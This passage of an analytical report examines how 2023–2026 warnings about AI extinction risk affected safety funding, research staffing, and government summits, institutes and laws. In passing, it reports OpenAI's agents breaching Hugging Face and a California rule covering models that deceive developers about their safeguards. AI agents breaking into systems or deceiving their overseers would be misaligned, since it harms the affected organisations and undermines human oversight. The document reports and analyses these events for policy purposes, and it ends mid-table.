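The best sign that the events of 2026 affected giving comes from Lightcone Commons. When it was announced in July, its organisers expected to distribute $15–25 million in the first round. By 1 November they expected to distribute about $45 million. The breach and Coxon's resignation both happened between those dates. If these events caused the increase, they probably did so by persuading committed donors to give more, since the funders named on the site were all on the original list. The number and quality of applications could also explain the increase.

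#### What the share listings could bring

New fortunes from AI companies could soon matter more than all of this. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away a tenth of that each year, it would come to $37 billion a year. Berger rounded this to "$40-ish billion" and compared it to four or five Gates Foundations. It is still less than a tenth of all American giving. Berger was describing Ransohoff's model and made no forecast of his own. When asked how much might pass through Coefficient, he said "we have basically no idea".

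Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company plans to put another 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches its employees' donations of shares. However, many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and Sam Altman has said that OpenAI won't list in 2026.

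AI safety will have to compete for this money with global health, animal welfare and other causes. At least one of Anthropic's co-founders intends to give to Trump Accounts, a US government savings programme for children. But even a small share would transform the field. Giving AI safety 3% of Ransohoff's $37 billion would provide $1.1 billion a year, about as much as Coefficient expects to give in 2026.

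These donors would have the money even if nobody published another warning, and many of them have worked for years alongside people who worry about extinction. A jump in safety funding in spring 2027, when staff can sell their shares, would therefore suggest that wealth was the cause, especially if the same people gave more to malaria charities at the same time. Publicity could even reduce the total. Pollard lists borrowing costs, turmoil at Nvidia and warnings about risks to humanity among the reasons sceptics doubt how much there will be to give away.

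### Research groups got the largest grants

The growth has been very uneven. Coefficient gave Redwood Research $36 million in November 2025, and its staff have since recommended more than $70 million over the next two years. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, is to receive $68 million over three years, more than double Coefficient's support over the previous four. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, got $160 million, Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far. Kairos, which trains people to work in AI safety, announced in September 2026 that it had raised $50 million, according to the EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety*.

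One smaller grant went to Jacob Tsimerman, who co-wrote the taxonomy of extinction scenarios and has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Coefficient approved $10 million towards his institute, where top mathematicians would work on AI safety, 12 days after first discussing it. Tsimerman's reputation as a mathematician and his ability to recruit others probably mattered more than the taxonomy.

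Other groups had to appeal for donations. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early debate about AI risk took place. It asked individuals for about $2 million to keep operating through 2026. A summary on Longterm Wiki attributes the shortage to political constraints that led institutional funders to withdraw. Small projects also face strong competition for grants. In one 2026 grant round, 581 applicants sought a share of $1 million, and 33 of them received an average of about $30,000.

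Campaign groups say they are less well funded than researchers. Eleven weeks after Coxon's resignation, Vael Gates wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that grassroots organisations had been "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field. Gates said this was true of both charities and non-profits that may lobby freely but can't offer donors a tax deduction. Gates founded a grassroots group, and the organisations wrote most of their own descriptions, so the appeal is not a neutral assessment. But its claim is consistent with Coefficient's biggest grants, which went to research and training.

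There are several possible reasons for the gap. Coefficient has too few staff to examine every proposal, so it favours those it considers most important. Campaigning is also more likely than a technical paper to embarrass a donor. The company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds says it doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. The fund is not opposed to political aims as such, since Tallinn's priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI. Some donors may also prefer to fund election campaigns. By October 2026, political committees that favour AI safety had become "a major funding force", according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

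### The groups that issued the warnings

Several of the organisations that created the publicity received their largest known gifts before it, although they should have gained the most from it if publicity attracts money. The Center for AI Safety received $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy in November 2022, in addition to the $4 million it received shortly before its one-sentence statement. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021, two years before the pause letter. Also in 2021, two cryptocurrency donors gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute almost $20 million, four years before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book.

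These gifts are consistent with the opposite sequence, in which funding comes first and pays for the warnings, but they don't rule out later gains. Showing a gain would require the groups' income to rise more after the statement or the book than the income of similar groups that stayed out of the news. Full annual accounts for PauseAI and ControlAI covering the months after September 2026 can't appear before 2027.

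The research groups Redwood, Epoch and FAR.AI are a partial comparison, since all three received large funding increases without having organised any of the famous warnings. An organisation could therefore grow very fast in these years without creating the publicity itself, as long as Coefficient thought highly of its work.

### Does money from AI companies compromise independence?

Much of the wealth that funds AI safety organisations is tied to the companies they are supposed to scrutinise. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that Redwood, one of two outside groups OpenAI brought in to analyse the Hugging Face breach, depends on Coefficient's grants. She adds that the next wave of such funding depends on the AI companies' share prices,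 and concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is "becoming a derivative" of those companies' valuations.

One danger is that evaluators will favour companies in which their donors own shares. Suppose an evaluator whose main donor has $50 million in Anthropic shares finds a fault in an Anthropic model that justifies a six-month delay. Even if the donor says nothing, the evaluator's director will know that publishing the finding could reduce next year's grant.

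A crash in the value of AI companies could also reduce funding for safety organisations. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026), who founded Manifund, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One respondent reported getting an estimate of 10% from Claude and said their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that the fortunes of the donors Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI. Another respondent replied that safety money might be worth much less after such a crash anyway. That is plausible if the crash came from a stall in AI progress, but less so if investors lost money while the systems kept improving.

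Some funders have tried to remove the conflict of interest. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it. In October 2026 Coefficient said that when it invests in AI companies as part of its work, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep its funding of AI policy independent.

These measures deal with personal profit better than with influence. Moskovitz and Tuna haven't disclosed which non-profit holds their Anthropic stake, so outsiders can't check who controls the shares or what they will eventually pay for. Coefficient's rule also doesn't bind the Anthropic employees who may soon become major donors and will still own company shares when they start giving.

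Astralis refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. Its planned $100 million for 2026 shows that funders can raise substantial sums without them, but that is only about a twentieth of what Manifund expects the field's funders to give.

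## People entering safety work

Money helps a safety-focused organisation only if it can find people to hire. Joining the field also demands more than saying one is worried in a poll, since people who retrain may turn down better-paid work. If publicity about extinction led many people to join, the field should have grown faster after 2023 than before.

### Two counts, three years apart

The most useful counts are Stephen McAleese's estimates of the size of the field, made in 2022 and 2025. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese (2022) listed the organisations he knew of and estimated how many people at each worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI. He added about 80 technical researchers who were independent, in training programmes or elsewhere in universities. This gave about 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers. 80,000 Hours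 also reached a total of 400 a few months later.

*What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, a forum discussion, gives McAleese's 2025 count of 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time equivalents in AI safety, or 1,100 in total. He searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then used each one's staff page, LinkedIn profile and publications to guess how many people worked on safety.

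McAleese's estimates for individual organisations can be far off. He estimated that the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley had 10 technical safety staff, but a researcher there thought it had about 18. He counted 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. He also missed many Chinese groups, and people who study AI safety in ordinary university departments without using the label. McAleese suspects that academic work has grown faster than the new organisations.

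About 110 of the 1,100 people worked at AI companies, and roughly 1,000 worked elsewhere. Those 1,000 still include government staff and some people at groups that work mainly on present harms, such as the AI Now Institute.

### Did growth speed up?

A fair test needs a growth rate estimated before the attention began. McAleese estimated in a 2022 article that the number of technical researchers had been rising by about 28% a year. At that rate, a workforce grows by a factor of about 2.1 (1.28³) in three years. He didn't estimate a rate for non-technical staff, so the table uses the technical rate for both groups.

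| | Technical | Non-technical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 estimate | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Projection for 2025 at 28% a year | 629 | 210 | 839 |
| 2025 estimate | 600 | 500 | 1,100 |
| Growth per year, 2022 to 2025 | 26% | 71% | 40% |

On these figures, the number of technical staff did not grow any faster. The field was about 260 people larger than projected, and non-technical staff accounted for the whole difference.

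McAleese published new annual growth rates with his 2025 count, 21% for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. Using them for the projection would be circular, because he fitted them to data that already include any surge after 2023. At 21% a year, 300 technical researchers would have become 531 by 2025, and the estimate of 600 would wrongly look like a speed-up. The 21% is also too low because he assumed in his 2025 model that each organisation has had its present staff since it was founded, which puts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. This inflates the early years and makes later growth look slower.

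The technical result has two weaknesses, which bias it in opposite directions. The 2022 figure included about 80 independent and other researchers, but the 2025 list has very few such researchers. Without them, the starting point is about 220 and the projection about 460, which would put the 2025 estimate about 30% above trend. However, the 2025 list includes nearly 40 technical organisations that already existed in 2022, while the 2022 list had only 20, so some of the apparent growth comes from better searching. Technical growth probably stayed near its old rate, though a modest speed-up is possible.

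The jump in the non-technical count is probably exaggerated, but it is too large to be entirely an artefact. McAleese's starting figure was uncertain, since one reader of the 2022 article argued that an early version should have counted about 55 people instead of 93. His 2025 list also covers more kinds of work. It includes government staff, with 50 people at the European AI Office, 25 at Britain's AI Security Institute and 10 at its American counterpart. Excluding these staff, two groups that focus on present harms and three quarters of the Leverhulme Centre's staff leaves about 355 people, still well above the projected 210.

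Founding dates suggest a smaller difference in growth between non-technical and technical staff. About 60% of the non-technical staff on the 2025 list work at organisations that existed by 2022. If those organisations had been as big then as they are now, non-technical staff would have increased by about two thirds in three years, and technical staff by a little over half. These figures understate growth, because the older organisations have hired people too. Non-technical staff grew faster by either method, but how much faster depends heavily on which method is used.

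The warnings of 2023 could well have contributed to that lead. Policy and campaigning depend on interest from politicians and the public, and someone who reads about a pause letter can join a campaign group without technical training. Yet PauseAI and ControlAI, both founded that year, account for only about 30 of the non-technical staff. The three government bodies account for 85, and ChatGPT, as well as the warnings, gave governments reason to act.

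The number of technical safety researchers kept growing at its old rate, although the loss of FTX's money at the end of 2022 should have slowed hiring. Publicity may have helped to sustain that growth, so the steady rate doesn't prove that attention had no effect. A rise in interest after ChatGPT could also have sustained it.

### A figure for 2026

BlueDot's *Startup studio* puts the number of people working full-time on AI safety at about 2,000. In an interview BlueDot published in October 2026, its head, Dewi Erwan, said "something like two to three thousand people" were working full-time on making AI go well. Neither source gives a method for its figure.

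At the old growth rate, the field would have grown from 400 people in 2022 to about 1,070 by late 2026. If Erwan and McAleese were counting the same thing, it has at least roughly doubled in a year. Some of that growth may be real, since funders had far more money to give in 2026. But "making AI go well" could include many people McAleese would have left out. Exaggeration is less likely, because BlueDot wants the workforce to reach 100,000 by 2030 and has more reason to stress how small it is.

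### Many more applicants than places

Demand for training has grown much faster than the field. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, the first time anyone could apply, and 4.3% in summer 2025. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers for summer 2026, a rate of 5.7%. The rate rose slightly because the programme had expanded. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes it as the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

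Most applicants to MATS wanted to do technical work. In the summer 2026 round, 1,683 people chose the track for empirical research, which involves running experiments on AI models, and 445 chose policy and strategy. Applicants could choose several tracks. The policy track was harder to enter, with offers going to 3.8% of those who chose it, compared with 6.4% for empirical research. Non-technical work may have grown faster than technical work since 2022, but it still attracts fewer applicants at MATS.

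*AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by one of the people who run MATS, reports that fellowship applications were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year and "deployed research talent" by a factor of 1.25. After three years at those rates, there would be almost six times as many applicants and almost twice as many working researchers. The growth rate for researchers is close to the 26% a year in McAleese's technical estimates, though the two figures may draw on some of the same information.

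Many research fellowships are even more selective, accepting fewer than 3% of applicants. Together they will probably produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, about twice the size of the whole field a year earlier, though some people will appear in that total more than once. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which follows more than 600 former fellows, found 13 who had gone directly between MATS and another programme, SPAR, and 13 who had gone directly between fellowships at the Centre for the Governance of AI and ERA.

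Shorter courses reach far more people. According to BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety*, the organisation has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, and hundreds of them now work on making AI go well. That is between 2% and 10% of those who took a course, and some would have joined the field without one.

The number of applications also overstates the number of interested people. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) found that 569 of the summer applicants, about 26%, had applied before. Someone who applies to six fellowships in spring and again in autumn submits 12 applications but can fill at most two places. Writing an application has become easier too, and MATS checks how much of each one an AI appears to have written.

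Better pay may have attracted some applicants. MATS offered fellows $5,000 a month for its autumn programme, plus housing, meals and travel, and raised the stipend to $6,400 for the winter (MATS, 2026). The offer is attractive to young programmers who can't find a job, whatever their views on AI extinction risk.

A larger pool could still help if programmes used it to choose better people, but there is little sign of this at MATS. In an overview of its selection data, MATS (2026) found that mentors' ratings of fellows barely changed over four successive groups, averaging between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10. Information from the application explained at most about a quarter of the differences in those ratings. A coding test predicted who got in but not who did well afterwards. MATS must therefore be turning away many people who would have done as well as those it accepted. The stable ratings are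 also evidence against the fear that rapid growth lowers standards, unless mentors have become less demanding.

### What brings people in

None of these numbers shows why people applied. Linking their career choices to publicity requires asking them what first interested them in safety work.

BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders* describes one route into the field, though a single case can't show how common it is. Ryan Kidd, an Australian quantum physicist who now helps to run MATS, changed direction during his doctorate after he discovered effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Effective altruists were recruiting people to AI safety through student groups, career advice and friends long before the pause letter, and that route could have kept growing without newspaper coverage.

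Some insiders doubt that fear of extinction brings in all of the newer recruits. In late 2025, a critic who hires for Lightcone Infrastructure complained that half of the fellows finishing MATS couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. A MATS organiser disputed this, but agreed that many mentors now cared more about skill at running experiments than about knowledge of AI safety strategy, and thought this was good. If the critic is even partly right, some applicants want a career in machine learning and are using a well-regarded programme to start one.

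MATS already asks applicants about their motivation. It could collect much better evidence by also asking when they first took AI risk seriously and what prompted it, then publishing the answers by year. If the share naming a news story, a book or a public warning rose sharply after 2023, that would be good evidence that publicity recruits people. The case would be much weaker if most applicants named a friend, a student group or their own experience of using AI. People's memories of such things are unreliable, but asking at the first application rather than years later could reduce that problem.

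### Applications after September 2026

The timing of application rounds makes it hard to see any early effect of Jacob Coxon's resignation. MATS closed applications for its winter programme on 6 September, two days before he resigned. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) notes that many other programmes starting in the winter had also closed applications by October. Most people inspired by the resignation will only be able to apply for places that start later in 2027.

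The MATS deadline for winter applications fell almost seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but before Coxon's resignation. An unusual jump in those applications could therefore be due to the breach or the higher stipend, but not to the resignation. A jump that appeared only in the following round would suggest that the cause was the resignation or the chief executives' calls for a slowdown.

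### Why applicants don't become staff

Late in 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders about the people they needed. Their main complaint was a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. If a research group has four senior staff who can each properly supervise three juniors, it has 12 junior places whether 200 people apply or 2,000. Extra money doesn't add places until the group finds a fifth senior researcher or one of its juniors becomes good enough to supervise.

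Organisations in this position hire very cautiously, because a junior who needs constant help takes time from everyone else. Teichman found that they relied above all on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a researcher they trusted. This favours people already connected to the field. A stranger with excellent marks who read about extinction in the news may look riskier to them than a less impressive former fellow whose mentor they know. Fellowships help outsiders earn such recommendations, but some employers thought three months was too short to tell whether someone could work independently.

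AI is making the shortage of experienced people worse. Experienced engineers can spot and correct badly designed AI-written code, whereas juniors often accept it and others have to rewrite it. Employers expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years. Publicity mostly reaches people at the start of their careers, so it may be increasing the supply of the workers organisations will want least.

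Teichman's interviews are not a representative survey, and MATS promotes its ability to train people to the field. Its own figures also complicate his account. Applications from prospective mentors have been rising by 2.2 times a year, faster than those from prospective fellows, and MATS accepted only 27% of them for winter 2026. Many people are evidently willing to mentor a fellow for three months, but either MATS considers most of them unsuitable or it lacks the space and money for more. Employing someone for years also takes more supervision than a fellowship does.

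Safety organisations are also short of suitable operations and policy staff. Without a good head of operations to run recruitment, contracts and budgets, a growing organisation may have to delay hiring researchers. Candidates for this job tend to be either experienced managers who know little about AI safety or committed newcomers who have never managed anyone. In policy work, many technically strong applicants don't know how a government makes decisions, which they can only learn properly by working in or near one.

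Grantmakers are even scarcer, with perhaps 30 to 60 working on AI safety worldwide in the spring of 2026. If they distributed everything Manifund expected funders to give that year, each would have been responsible for $30 million to $60 million. That helps explain why Coefficient can't examine every proposal.

The field's leaders also chose to grow slowly. *AI safety undervalues founders* recalls an influential 2022 memo, which argued that a mass movement would dilute the field's quality, and accuses funders of sometimes deliberately holding new organisations back. When millions of people heard about extinction scenarios in spring 2023, many of their potential recruiters had recently read advice against recruiting them. The essay's author runs a training programme and acknowledges a conflict of interest in calling for faster growth. He argues that strict standards for grants and advanced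 programmes can exclude weak candidates, and that most of the world's talented people have never considered the field.

Programmes have begun to look for experienced people. The November 2026 version of cleverhack's map lists a new paid fellowship for senior security professionals, an intensive course in Washington for technical people moving into policy, and a residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders. These could ease the shortage of supervisors sooner than training another thousand graduates, though the residency may draw experienced people to Anthropic.

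### Competition from AI companies

AI companies compete with safety organisations for many of the same people and can pay them more. The leading companies have been growing by two to three times a year, according to *AI safety undervalues founders*, while the number of working safety researchers has grown by a quarter. Anthropic also runs its own safety fellowship. More than 40% of the first group of fellows later joined the company full-time, according to an unofficial copy of its 2026 call for applications.

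AI companies also help bring people into safety work. Their researchers mentor fellows at MATS, and the chance of a job at Anthropic or Google DeepMind probably persuades some people to apply who would otherwise have ignored AI safety. Many of the people these companies hire continue to work on safety. They may have more influence there than they would elsewhere, because some safety work, such as changing how a commercial model behaves without making it less useful, can only be done inside a company.

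Losing a senior researcher harms a safety-focused organisation much more than losing a junior one. An independent group loses little when Anthropic hires a new graduate whom the group had no one to supervise. When a company hires an experienced researcher away, the group loses that person's work and can no longer take on the people they could have supervised.

McAleese's count may also understate the growth in technical work by missing some researchers at companies. His 2025 list has 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and several readers thought these numbers were too low. One put Google DeepMind's team at more than 40. If McAleese missed a hundred company researchers, technical staff grew faster than the 28% trend. But because the companies pay for these jobs, the extra growth would be weak evidence that public alarm brings people into the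 field.

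## Government interest: summits, institutes and laws

Political support is easier to exaggerate than funding or staffing, because a president can quote a warning about extinction in a speech without spending anything, and a government can open an institute that has no power over companies. Laws are harder to pass because they make companies do things they might prefer not to do. Since 2023, speeches, institutes and laws have come at different times and often for different reasons.

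### What officials have said

The one-sentence statement of May 2023 reached heads of government within months. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted its phrase "the risk of extinction from AI" in her State of the Union speech on 13 September. ANSA (2023) reported that she also called for a global panel of scientists, technology companies and independent experts, modelled on the UN's climate panel. Six weeks later Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted the same statement but added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk.

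Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration didn't mention extinction or commit any signatory to passing a law. The governments also backed a scientific report on AI's dangers, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

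In February 2025, France called its summit in Paris the AI Action Summit and gave much more time to investment than earlier summits had. The American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Scientists were still warning about extinction, but elections had removed Sunak and returned Donald Trump to office. What governments say about AI risk seems to depend at least as much on who is in office as on how many experts are worried.

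In Britain, interest continued among ordinary legislators. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that more than 100 parliamentarians had backed a call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI ran the campaign, and the campaign text opens with a reference to the extinction statement. This is one of the few cases where a safety-focused organisation can count the politicians it won over with that argument. But politicians risk little by signing, and ControlAI briefed many of them privately, which makes the signatures better evidence for the effect of lobbying than of publicity.

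American politicians rarely discussed extinction in public before September 2026. Kahn recalls that when they debated AI regulation at all, they talked about data centres and electricity bills, jobs, education, mental health, discrimination and civil liberties. Some had heard the argument about extinction in private. Senator Adam Schiff of California wrote that he had "been hearing about the existential threat to humankind for years" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), published five days after Jacob Coxon resigned. He doubted that all his colleagues had heard about it too.

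President Trump at first dismissed the warnings, calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, according to the Associated Press. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes him describing a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. Some Republicans in close races were more cautious about AI. Senator Susan Collins wanted to balance its promise against its risks, and Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan, said the country must slow its development. On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence.

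Chinese officials also spoke more openly in 2026. In September, Kahn reported that the country's top spy had warned that AI could pose a risk to the Communist Party, a narrower worry than human extinction. In November, an essay in Qiushi, the party's theory journal, said that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. By then, American and Chinese officials had agreed to hold regular talks on AI. It is hard to tell from outside whether a government's warnings about AI come from fear or from wanting a say in what American companies build.

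### The institutes

Britain committed £100 million to a taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023, after the pause letter but before the extinction statement. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. It tests companies' models with their consent and has no power to stop a release. It has reported funding of £66 million a year, more than the whole field of AI safety spent in 2020.

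Ministers renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. They said it would focus on crime and national security and would not work on bias or free speech. The institute remained interested in loss of control, and that July it started a £15 million fund for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend).

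The American institute had much less money. The Biden administration announced it during the Bletchley summit and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024 but never passed a law to make it permanent. Supporters of such a law made an economic case. In a letter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*, they argued that without the institute the United States risked "ceding leadership to other countries", and that safety would make people trust AI and therefore use it.

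In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the administration's main policy documents from July 2025 to March 2026 as a sharp turn from Biden's approach towards winning a race with China.

The government's behaviour then changed because of Anthropic's Mythos, a model announced in April 2026 that was far better than earlier models at breaking into computer systems. *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), by Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, describes what followed. After months of dismissing national security risks from AI, the White House ordered a voluntary programme, headed by the National Security Agency, to test models' hacking abilities before release. On 12 June the government used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's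 Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public altogether.

Pressure on companies grew after the task force began work. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the task force gave leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The article also describes approval before release as the administration's current approach.

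The toughest federal action on AI so far has come from a president who called the fear of extinction a hoax. The steps taken in spring and early summer came before both the Hugging Face breach and Coxon's resignation, and fear of hacking is enough to explain them. The order to hire auditors came after both events, so public alarm may have contributed to it.

### California's two attempts

Safety-focused organisations have had their clearest influence in state law. In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means that it proposed or helped to write the bill and lobbies for it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists three sponsors for the bill, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the group that published the extinction statement. The others were Encode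 Justice, a youth group that began by campaigning against biased algorithms, and Economic Security California Action. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) say that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft the bill.

SB 1047 would have applied to the largest and most expensive models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to switch off models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. The committee's analysis described the bill's aim as avoiding the "more catastrophic possibilities about which experts have raised alarms", so in this case the link between the warnings and a bill is documented. The bill itself dealt with disasters short of extinction. Gluck (2024),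 in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, lists cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction among the "critical harms" it covered.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, which Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported and OpenAI, among others, opposed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous. He argued that it could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He did not reject the idea of catastrophic risk, and he asked a group of experts to recommend workable rules.

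Wiener used their report for a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, joined by the Secure AI Project. According to *What They Are Saying*, from the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener, the law mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and let employees report serious dangers without punishment.

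SB 53 was much weaker than the first bill. It creates no new liability for harm, and a California Assembly committee recorded amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Anthropic supported SB 53.

But SB 53 kept a provision aimed at loss of control. For example, a developer must tell the state if it finds during testing that its model has deceived it about how well its safeguards against bioweapons are working, and the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Legislators who cared only about fraud or teenagers' mental health would have had little reason to write such a rule. Evidence of loss-of-control risks had also grown, according to the experts' report.

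SB 1047 failed in 2024, but SB 53 succeeded in 2025, when risk and safety had become less prominent in AI news. This timing doesn't support a simple link between attention and law. The second bill was less demanding, had the support of the governor's own experts and faced weaker industry opposition. These differences explain its success better than any change in public alarm does.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

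In December 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which Hinton and Bengio had endorsed. According to Bullock, its transparency rules are substantially identical to California's. Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that also requires independent audits.

Bullock favours such laws but points out that they can force companies to do little. Elon Musk's xAI complied with the Californian law by publishing a short, general account of its precautions. In Illinois, the company under audit pays the auditor, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding.

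The European Union already had a broader law, the AI Act. The Commission proposed it in 2021, so the famous warnings of 2023 can't have prompted it, but they may have affected the rules that negotiators later added for the most capable general-purpose models. Bengio then chaired one of the working groups that wrote the code of practice for those models. The Union requires companies to show their safety plans to a government agency, whereas California makes them publish a less detailed version.

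### Congress in 2026

No US federal law yet sets safety rules for the most advanced AI. The first serious attempt of 2026 was the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a draft in June. Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to support it. The draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year, ten times the maximum Congress allowed its predecessor for 2024. Developers would have had to publish safety plans, report incidents and accept outside audits.

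In return, the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In a joint letter published by Check My Ads, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, 130 organisations asked Congress to reject it. Many objectors were concerned about issues other than catastrophe. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that unions and critics of the technology industry opposed the bill over workers, child safety and civil rights. A safety group told Roll Call, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

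Obernolte and Trahan revised the draft over seven weeks and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 21 July. *What They're Saying*, from Trahan's office, collected praise from several groups that had sent comments. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said the sponsors deserved credit for taking feedback seriously. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" but thought it would be hard to pass.

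The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would override state laws at once, while the federal audit system would take years to set up. The group also objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations and let companies make the first decision about releasing a dangerous model.

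OpenAI disclosed its agents' breach the day the FRONTIER Act appeared, so the breach can't explain the seven weeks of work on that bill. It did help other bills. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, presented as a response to the breach. The Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The AI Policy Network, a safety group, supported the bill.

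Probably the sponsors had already been working on the idea and the breach gave them a good moment to present it. Lieu had signed the extinction statement in May 2023, so he was already persuaded of the danger. Two days is also very little time to write a bill and find a Republican partner.

The Office of Rep. Whitesides says that another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, "responds directly to Pacing the Frontier", the July statement by AI company employees. The bill would make CAISI track how far AI systems are doing the research that produces their successors, which would supply some of the measurements that any tool for pacing development would need.

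The September warnings brought more activity in Congress but no votes. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders to vote on their AI bill. John Kennedy had a kill-switch bill and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, but *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for any of the three proposals. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of agreement partly to Trump's opposition.

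Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. Safety advocates objected loudly, and within days the company said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic evidently cares what these advocates think, though nobody outside the company knows how much the draft will change.

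By early December Congress had three stronger proposals. All would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
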